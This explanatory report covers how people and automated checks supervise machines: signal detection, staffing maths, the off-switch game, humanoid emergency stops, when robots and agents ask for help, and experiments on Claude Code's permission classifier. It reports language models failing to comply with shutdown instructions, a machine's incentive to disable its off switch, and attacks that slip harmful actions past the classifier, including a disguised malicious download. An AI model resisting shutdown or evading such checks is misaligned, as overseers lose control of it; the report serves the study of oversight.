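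In visual search experiments, people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and their threshold for reporting one rises when targets are rare. An early study cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that cutting the frequency of targets from 50% to 1% raised the share missed from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a standardised difference of 1.8, which is very large), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Expertise made no reliable difference, so radiologists and baggage screeners seem to be affected much as novices are.

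The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%, though errors in a good AI system may be much rarer than that. The studies also had people search images, which is a different task from answering a permission prompt.

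Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the other way and put more things in the rare category. In a driving task, rare hazards changed drivers' thresholds only when the drivers received feedback. Developers get a kind of feedback when a command they approved runs without trouble, so the habit of approving should be stronger there than in work such as screening job applicants, where people usually don't learn whether a decision was right.

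Some remedies change supervisors' sensitivity, while others change their threshold. Telling supervisors to be more careful mostly moves their threshold, so they catch more errors but also stop more harmless actions. A clearer display of what a command will delete should raise their sensitivity, so they can catch more errors while stopping fewer harmless actions. The machine's own output can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that seeing an AI system's recommendation changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and so which errors they make. The distinction also applies when a language model does the checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out two ways a long record of an agent's working steps could affect such a checker, which an accuracy figure alone would not distinguish. The record might make flawed work harder to tell from sound work,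 or it might make the checker quicker to reject everything, including correct work.

Signal detection requires a correct answer to score each decision against. Langer, Baum and Schlicker show that establishing one is harder for unfairness than for inaccuracy, because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Two supervisors who apply different standards to a hiring system can each have perfect sensitivity by their own standard and still disagree about which applicants it treated unfairly.

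### Having enough people to answer

Even a supervisor with excellent judgement can't answer a request that is still waiting in a queue. The basic calculation of workload multiplies the number of calls per hour by the length of each call. If a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each robot asks for help once every two hours, and each call takes 30 seconds, the staff receive 500 calls an hour. That is a little over four hours of work, enough to keep about four people busy.

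If each robot instead calls every ten minutes, the company gets 6,000 calls an hour. Answering them takes fifty hours of work, so it needs at least fifty people. Ten people could answer only 1,200 calls an hour, and the queue would grow by 4,800 calls every hour. A robot that called at the end of the first hour would wait four hours for an answer.

A manager with ten staff and 6,000 calls an hour might be tempted by two changes that would improve the operations centre's response times. The staff could clear the queue by spending six seconds on each call, but they would hardly look at the problem. Engineers could also raise the level of uncertainty at which a robot asks for help, which would shorten the queue but leave more wrong decisions unexamined.

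The calculation also gives a limit for a real fleet. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for roughly 3,000 cars. If each call took 30 seconds, which is an assumption and not a company figure, the staff could answer 8,400 calls an hour without a pause, or one from each car about every 21 minutes.

Calls don't arrive at regular intervals, so a company needs more people than the basic calculation suggests. Hickert and colleagues studied this for driverless cars that join a motorway. In their model, a remote supervisor takes control of a car whenever it and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within a few seconds. The car can't wait, so a call that finds nobody free is a danger, though not necessarily a crash. They assume that calls arrive at random and independently of each other, and their numerical examples use an average of 30 seconds per merge. If the calls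 would keep *a* people busy on average and *k* people are on duty, the share of calls that find nobody free is:

(aᵏ / k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

*a* is about 4.2 for the 1,000 robots that each call for help every two hours. In theory, five people could do the work, but they would perform poorly if every call needed an immediate answer.

| People on duty | Calls that find nobody free |
|---|---|
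| 5 | 21% |
| 8 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 12 | 0.09% |

Large pools of staff are more efficient than small ones because a busy moment at one site often coincides with a quiet one at another. If the same 1,000 robots were split among ten sites, each with its own staff, every site would need three people to keep unanswered calls below 1%, or thirty in total, compared with ten for one central team. But a central team may not know that a hospital locks its east corridor at night, and the formula doesn't account for such knowledge.

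The assumption of independent calls is the weakest part of the model, because machines of the same type often need help for the same reason. Suppose a storm makes 300 of the robots call for help in the same minute. Ten people who answer 30-second calls need fifteen minutes to get through them, even if no other robot calls. The section on accident investigations describes real surges like this. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models the problem mathematically and uses data on New York taxis and GM Cruise's self-driving cars to estimate how many remote operators a driverless taxi fleet would need.

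People also need breaks. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), which has one person guide several robot arms in turn, includes in its calculation the share of time the person is working. If staff can spend three quarters of a shift on calls, the earlier example needs sixty-seven people instead of fifty. A company that runs its robots day and night needs about four times as many employees as it has people on duty, because a week has 168 hours and a working week has about 40.

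Employing too few operators can also cancel the savings from automation. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), which simulates remotely driven trucks, concludes that having fewer operators per vehicle lengthens waits and makes the freight operation inefficient. Reducing the number of calls for help works better. Hickert and colleagues calculate that if driverless cars already on the motorway make room for those joining it, the need for supervisors falls by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors per car also falls as more cars become driverless, because more of the surrounding traffic can cooperate.

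Unlike a call from a machine, an override depends on a person noticing which machine needs attention. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) observe in *Scaled Autonomy* that people lose this ability as the number of robots grows. They record which robot a person chooses to help when there are only a few, then train software to make the same choice across a large fleet. Because the software learns from the person's choices, a type of trouble that the person overlooked in the small fleet will probably go unnoticed in the large one too.

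### Why a machine might accept being switched off

The models so far assume that the machine obeys when someone tells it to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that pursues a goal would have reason to obey. Such a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a built-in survival instinct, if it can't finish its task once it is off. They propose a machine that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is.

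In the game, the machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Suppose that a coding agent could delete an old database. If the developer no longer needs the data, the deletion is worth +10 to the developer, and if they do need it, −20. Switching off is worth 0. The agent estimates a 70% chance that nobody needs the data. If it deletes the database without asking, the expected value is:

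0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent asks, and the developer always knows the right answer, the developer allows the deletion in the good case and stops it in the bad one. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The agent's goal is the developer's benefit, so asking is the best choice even though the agent may be switched off, because the developer's answer gives it information it doesn't have. If lightning pressed the off switch at random, the agent would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave the switch working.

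The advantage shrinks when the developer makes mistakes or the agent is more confident. The table shows the expected value when the developer answers wrongly 10% of the time, and when the agent is 99% sure that nobody needs the data.

| | Agent 70% sure | Agent 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Asks a developer who never errs | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Asks a developer who errs 10% of the time | 5.7 | 8.9 |

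The agent that is 70% sure should ask unless the developer is wrong more than about 46% of the time. For the agent that is 99% sure, that threshold is about 2%. An agent that was completely certain would have no reason to accept correction from anyone who ever made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving.

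They also derive a general formula for the machine's incentive to wait, for the case where its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

incentive = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the machine's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of its belief, which measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, so it measures how well the person tells good actions from bad ones. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine should wait when the result is positive. Its uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only if the person has some ability to tell good actions from bad ones, which a supervisor who approves everything does not show.

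Confidence does no harm if it is correct, but an agent that is 99% sure when the true chance is 70% deletes the database without asking. This gives an average value of 1, although asking even the error-prone developer would have given 5.7. Making a machine doubt everything wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then do little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a machine that has to learn a person's preferences from what the person communicates. It proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain,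 though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

The game ignores the time the developer spends answering. If that time is worth 1 per answer, the agent that is 99% sure shouldn't ask even a perfect developer, because its expected payoff is 8.9 if it asks and 9.7 if it doesn't. Including the developer's time hardly weakens the case for asking when the agent is 70% sure.

The person in the original game also errs mainly when little is at stake, which is a fairly convenient assumption, but a developer with approval fatigue, who clicks "allow" out of habit, will allow a disastrous command as readily as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the game, which is that the machine can learn only from the person's decision. If it could learn what it needs elsewhere, it might have reason to disable the switch first, find out, and then decide for itself.

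A larger assumption is that the designers have made the person's interests the machine's goal, which the game doesn't show how to do. The game also covers only one way of ignoring a stop order. Two of the simulated robots that Qin and colleagues tested couldn't detect an override at all, and no amount of uncertainty about human wishes would have changed that.

### What the models assume about people

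All four models describe a person by a few fixed numbers, such as an error rate or a call length. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, warns against overly optimistic assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions, and treating these numbers as fixed can be a subtle example. An organisation may measure a catch rate of 80% in the first month, when supervisors are fresh and know they are being checked, and then use that figure for years. If skill fades as Bainbridge described and the success rate of each of the five steps falls from 90% to 80%, the override's success rate drops from 59% to 33%.

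The numbers also affect each other. A longer queue shortens the time per call, which probably lowers sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, which moves the threshold even when there is no queue. None of the models has a term for a supervisor's fear of stopping a production line, but the cost of a false stop in signal detection can represent it if that cost is measured for the supervisor as well as the company.

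A last example combines rarity with learning. Suppose the coding agent improves, so that only 10 of its 10,000 requests are dangerous instead of 100. Its supervisor gets used to approving requests and now catches 30% of the dangerous ones instead of 80%. Seven dangerous requests get through, compared with 20 before, so the company is safer even though its supervision is much worse. If an update then brings back the old error rate and the supervisor's habits don't change at once, 70 dangerous requests get through, more than three times as many as before the agent improved.

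## Tests of the machine: does it stop, and does it ask?

Human supervision works only if the machine stops when told to and asks for help when it needs it. An organisation can test both behaviours without a real supervisor, by sending stop commands at chosen moments and setting tasks in which the machine should ask a question. In laboratory tests, some language models have failed to comply with instructions to shut down, so a tester should check what the machine does and not assume that it will obey a command it understands. Robots need further testing because a robot can obey a stop command perfectly and still hurt someone.

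### Three ways to stop a machine

On a factory machine, one human action sets off the emergency stop, usually a press on a red button. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* warns that people often confuse the emergency stop with a stop category, which describes how the machine comes to rest. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of the company's robot arms:

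- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The robot maker ABB lets the owner choose between those two in its *Safety manual for robot*. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can move again if its controls fail, which is a good reason to exclude it. The rule depends on a machine being harmless without power, which is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor.

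Safety standards also classify the emergency stop as a complementary measure, meaning it supplements fences and sensors but can't replace them. It doesn't keep anyone away from the machine, and it does nothing until somebody presses the button.

### Why a robot without power can fall on someone

A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. To stand still, it has to keep its centre of mass above the area of floor enclosed by its feet, called the support polygon. During a step, the centre of mass can be outside that area because the robot is about to catch itself with the other foot. If the power goes off at that moment, the robot can't place that foot and falls.

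*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), from a study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, gives the average humanoid robot's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. With its joints locked, such a robot would fall roughly like a tipping pole. A uniform pole of that height, starting at rest with a lean of five degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h), so a bystander has very little time to step aside. If the joints go limp, the robot probably crumples closer to its feet, but it can still trap a child or a pet.

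The standard safe state for a fixed robot arm is brakes locked and power off. Prather and Keller conclude that designers of humanoids must instead assume that a locked pose is unstable. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article from the safety-controls company Fort Robotics, argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

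The evidence for this danger comes mostly from mechanics rather than accident records. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, manufacturers say they know of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. But few humanoids work near people yet, and some now weigh nearly 90 kg.

Early versions of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid robot for moving containers in warehouses and factories, had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. The company later put the safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the motors powered until Digit can halt without falling over.

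### What has to keep working during a stop

Prather and Keller give an example scale for classifying what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The table's right-hand column adds what each behaviour depends on.

| Level | What the robot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every component | Nothing |
| 1 | Applies brakes to take energy out of its motion | The brakes |
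| 2 | Curls up to reduce the area it can hit, whatever is around it | Motors, joint control and power |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings, then plans and makes a move to a safe state | All of the above, plus cameras and planning software |
| 3-1 | Does the same after losing its main power source | All of the above, plus reserve power |
| 4 | Acts at all times so that a failure would not endanger people nearby | Nothing after the failure, but sensing and control before it |

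A category 0 stop is crude, but it works even when the robot's software has crashed. A level 3 robot handles a stop much better if its cameras and software are working, but a fault in either may be why someone pressed the button. A level 4 robot avoids this dependence by preparing for the failure in advance. For example, it could always hold a pose from which it would fall away from the nearest person. This would limit the work it can do, and in a crowd there may be no safe direction to fall.

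The proposed scale classifies a robot by the highest level it can reach. That is a weak basis for a safety decision, because a robot that plans a careful exit after a knee fault may drop when its battery fails. An assessor should record the level the robot reaches under each kind of fault and give the most weight to the lowest.

Manufacturers have chosen different points on this scale. Neura Robotics told Mint that after a fault its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses in on itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots' batteries and electronics in a heavy wheeled base. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, is meant to make the emergency stop unnecessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how it watches for people and then moves away, stops or sits down. A seated robot has much less far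 to fall. So far, the evidence for Digit 5 is the company's own description and a promotional video. Before the launch, Agility's Melonee Wise said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that "zero" humanoids were safe enough to share a space with workers without a barrier.

### The standard that ISO is writing

Existing robot standards each leave a gap, and BSI, the British standards body, makes the case for a new one. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance themselves, the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply in factories. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies of humanoid safety, also found that key standards lag behind the technology.

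ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is writing the missing standard, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage. The draft is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shopping centre or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will later cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

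*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That seems sensible while designs are changing so fast, but an outcome requirement is only as strong as the test for it, and Prather and Keller found no published standard test for a robot's balance.

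Mint reports that the ISO standard for humanoids is expected in mid-2028. The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, so for more than a year manufacturers will have no dedicated ISO standard to cite when they argue that their humanoids are safe.

### How to test a stop

Engineers usually rate a safety function by its chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Important safety functions on industrial robots typically have to reach "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Engineers can calculate this for a button, a relay and a brake because those parts fail at fairly steady rates. But a humanoid can fall because the floor is wet or a box is heavy, even when all its parts work. Prather and Keller therefore want tests that count how often the robot succeeds under given conditions, much as developers of autonomous vehicles already examine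 failures that involve no broken part.

The six proposed tests cover standing, walking, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall and physical contact with a person. In the fall test, the tester topples the robot and measures the force of the impact, how often and how fast the robot recovers, and its final pose. A tester can also push the robot while it works to check that it falls in the intended direction.

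The timing of the stop matters as much as the conditions, because a robot that halts halfway through lowering a load may create a new hazard. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with an exit plan the organisation approved beforehand. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawing authorisation from a fault, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. The organisation should record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

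If a walking robot falls only when it is stopped during one particular fifth of its stride, tests on a standing robot would never reveal the problem. Ten stops at random moments in the stride would miss it about 11% of the time, and thirty would miss it about 0.1%.

The distance at which the robot starts to react also needs testing. As an illustration, Prather and Keller describe a robot that stands almost motionless, with both feet on the ground, whenever someone enters a zone around it. The zone's radius could match the robot's height, with an extension in the direction of travel. If the robot takes one second to settle and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a robot 1.6 metres tall has to detect the person at least 3.2 metres away. A tester can measure the settling time and the detection distance, with the person coming from behind a shelf as well as across an open floor.

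Prather and Keller acknowledge that the possible combinations of task, load, floor and disturbance far outnumber the tests anyone could write, and that researchers have not yet shown how well good test results predict safe behaviour at work. They add that nobody knows what force limits for physical contact would suit a humanoid, since the existing limits were worked out for single arms on a stable base.

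### How a robot can decide when to ask

A stop test begins when someone sends the command, but a robot that needs help must decide for itself when to ask. The obvious basis for that decision is its own confidence. Language models can assign a probability to each possible action, but the raw probabilities are unreliable. A model may choose the wrong action 30% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

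Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for this by setting the threshold from past cases in which people know the right answer. Ren, Dixit, Bodrova and colleagues (2023) first used it for this purpose with language-model planners in *Robots That Ask For Help*, and called their system KnowNo. With a small, invented set of 19 past instructions to a kitchen robot, it works like this:

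1. For each past instruction, the planner lists possible actions and gives each a probability. A person marks the correct action.
2. The engineers note the probability that the planner gave to the correct action in each case, and sort these 19 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, say 15%, and multiply it by the number of cases plus one: 0.15 × 20 = 3. The threshold is then the third-lowest number. If the lowest four are 0.08, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.34, the threshold is 0.30.
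4. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action with a probability of 0.30 or more.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose someone tells the robot to bring "the cup", and it sees three. It assigns a probability of 0.50 to the blue cup, 0.35 to the green cup and 0.15 to the measuring cup. Only the blue and green cups reach the threshold, so the robot asks "blue or green?". If the probabilities had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the blue cup would have reached the threshold, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

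The reasoning behind the third step is short. If the new instruction is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all of them are sorted by the probability of the correct action. The robot drops the correct action only if the new case takes one of the lowest three places, and the chance of that is 3/20, or 15%. In general, with *n* past cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest probability, where

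k = ε(n + 1), rounded down.

A planner with poor confidence estimates still meets the 15% limit, but it has to ask more often.

The allowed error rate also controls how often the robot asks for help. If the engineers allow only 5%, then *k* is 1 and the threshold drops to 0.08. All three cups in the first example now remain as options. Even the clear case of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 leaves two options, so the robot asks there as well.

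The chance of error grows over a longer task, as it does over the steps of an override. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the planner gave to any correct step. Ren and colleagues tested the system on simulated and real robots with ambiguous instructions, and report that it reached their chosen success rate with 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

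### What the guarantee leaves out

The 15% limit covers only the chance that the correct action is missing from the robot's shortlist. To turn this into a success rate, Ren and colleagues assume that a helper is available and chooses correctly. If the correct action is on the shortlist in 850 of 1,000 tasks and the robot asks for help in 400 of those, a helper who is wrong 10% of the time causes 40 of them to fail. The success rate then falls from 85% to 81%. If there are too few helpers, some answers will also arrive late or not at all.

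The limit is an average over all tasks, so it can hide a bad result in a rare kind of task. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tasks are ordinary and the shortlist contains the correct action in 90% of them. If it contains the correct action in only 40% of the 100 rare tasks, the overall figure is still 85%. A hospital might care most about the rare tasks. Calibrating separately for each kind of task fixes this, but it requires enough past cases of each.

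When there are few past cases, the threshold also depends heavily on which cases happen to be included. With 19 cases, the true rate at which the shortlist contains the correct action averages 85% across possible sets, but it could easily be 77% or 93% for any one set. With 999 cases, it would typically be within about one percentage point of 85%.

The most fragile assumption is that new cases resemble the old ones. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may be confidently wrong in another, and no threshold taken from the first kitchen's data would reveal it. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* by letting the threshold change during use. Their robot widens its margin of uncertainty after errors and narrows it after successes, and the method allows for people giving feedback only some of the time. When they changed how the human expert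 wanted the task done, in simulation and on a real robot arm, the robot registered more uncertainty, asked for more help and learned the new behaviour faster than it did with the comparison methods. But the threshold adapts only after the robot has started to go wrong, and only if someone corrects it, which is acceptable when the robot is stacking cups but not when it is handing out medicines.

Many robots use models that turn camera images directly into arm movements without first listing options. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that reads such a model's internal signals during the movement and estimates how likely the movement is to fail. They set the alarm level with conformal prediction. On tasks absent from its training, in simulation and on real robots, the detector balanced accuracy and early warning better than the alternatives. An alarm is useful only if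 the robot can still pause or back out, so a tester should measure how much time remains when the alarm comes.

### Whether software agents ask at the right moment

A software agent can fail to ask when it should, or ask when it doesn't need to. Unlike Anthropic's records of Claude Code, a benchmark can measure both mistakes, because its developers decide in advance which tasks call for a question.

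*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a language model can decide when to call a tool, such as a calendar or a payment system, when to ask the user for missing information, and when to say that none of its tools can do the job. Most earlier benchmarks tested only whether a model called the right tool correctly, which rewards a model that always calls something. The leading models tested on *When2Call* had a lot of room for improvement.

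Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used longer tasks in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They shortened real reports of software faults so that important details were missing, and a simulated user who had the full report answered the agent's questions. When agents asked, they obtained useful information and fixed more faults. But they had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so some worked on without the missing details. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both benchmarks, so the method is more useful than the scores.

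A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed requests from needless ones. If half the tasks in a benchmark lack necessary information, an agent that never asks and an agent that always asks both score 50%. But the first would guess which customer's records to delete, while the second would only annoy its user. A test should therefore report missed requests as a share of the tasks that needed a question, and needless requests as a share of those that did not.

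As with a supervisor's stops, the share of an agent's questions that are justified depends on how often a question is needed. If only 5% of everyday tasks are incomplete, an agent that asks a question in 70% of the incomplete tasks and 15% of the complete ones will ask roughly four needless questions for every useful one.

Neither error rate shows whether a question came in time. For example, an agent might ask "should I keep a backup?" after it has deleted the database. A tester can mark the first irreversible step in each task and count a question as successful only if the agent asks it before that step. The tester should then give an unexpected answer, such as "no, leave it alone", and check that the agent complies. If testers always say yes, an agent could ignore their answers without anyone finding out.

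## Experiments with human supervisors

An agent that asks permission before a dangerous step is safe only if the person refuses. Experimenters can test supervisors by planting a dangerous request or a wrong recommendation and counting how many let it through. In several of the experiments below, most supervisors let it through, but the results vary widely with the task, the supervisor's experience and how easily the supervisor can check the machine.

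### Permission prompts: people and an automatic check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research firm recruited for a coding study. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour they were measuring. Claude Code asked them to approve its actions in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

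Anthropic compared the testers with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have run in auto mode by default instead of asking for approval each time.

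Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the check stopped (800) and the number that only a tester stopped (6). The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have refused about 16 if they had been as good at spotting these as they were overall. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Commands that get past the check seem to be harder for people to recognise too.

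The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, people who click through prompts quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and part of the drop would reflect who they were rather than fatigue.

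Anthropic sells the product that did better in its own experiment, so an independent replication would be valuable. The code also did not belong to the testers, and some may have realized that nothing in it could be harmed. A developer whose own customer database is at stake might read more carefully. But users approve 97% of permission prompts in real sessions, so clicking through is not limited to the experiment.

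The more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the 89% means little on its own. Anthropic had earlier reported that in real use the check missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if the invented coding agent from the discussion of signal detection made 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, the check would stop 83 dangerous requests and about 40 harmless ones. The human supervisor in that example stopped 80 dangerous requests and 495 harmless ones. If the figures hold, the check does better because it is good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, not because it blocks a lot.

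Anthropic offers three other kinds of evidence for the check, of varying strength. For one, it graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and an AI model did the grading.

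Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked the check by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes the result more convincing.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent.

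In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts make people careless and that auto mode is the better arrangement. But he notes that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He gives an example of an attack that might get through, in which the instructions for a test software package tell the agent to download some "model files" first. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. A person who reads only the command would probably approve it too. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that a wrong approval matters less.

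### Requests whose danger is unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same automatic check on harder cases than the clearly dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 tasks for an agent that manages software systems. Each task makes clear what the user wants, but not which files or machines the user means, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action is. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying which ones count as old. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared the check's decision on each with an answer key.

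The check missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because it never examined 36.8% of the actions. It lets the agent edit files within the user's project without review, on the assumption that dangerous actions pass through typed commands. But agents often achieve the same effect by editing a file. They tended to do this on clean-up tasks when the usual tool was unavailable, and the miss rate on those tasks reached 92.9%.

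The other, more troubling reason is that the check distinguished dangerous actions from harmless ones only about as well as chance. Among the 160 actions it examined, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, was roughly zero.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, which are unlike most real work. Anthropic has also changed the check since their test, for instance by giving it more information about whether a code repository is public or private. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the check fails today. It does show that people can still help with ambiguous cases, because whether an ambiguous deletion is dangerous depends on what the user meant, which the user can judge better than any classifier can.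 Asking the user a short question about such a deletion would make better use of their attention than fifty prompts about harmless commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Approving commands is repetitive, and the testers had little reason to care about the result. Radiologists, by contrast, train for years to spot what others miss. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next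 forty were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the journal publisher's account, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others but still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because the group had only five people.

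Every reading came with a suggestion, so we can't tell from the table how well the same radiologists would have done alone. Correct suggestions may have helped them, in which case harm from wrong ones accounts for only part of the difference between the columns. José Daniel Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. He concludes from the experiment that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening. The effect could be larger when errors are rarer, because people check a system less when it is nearly always right.

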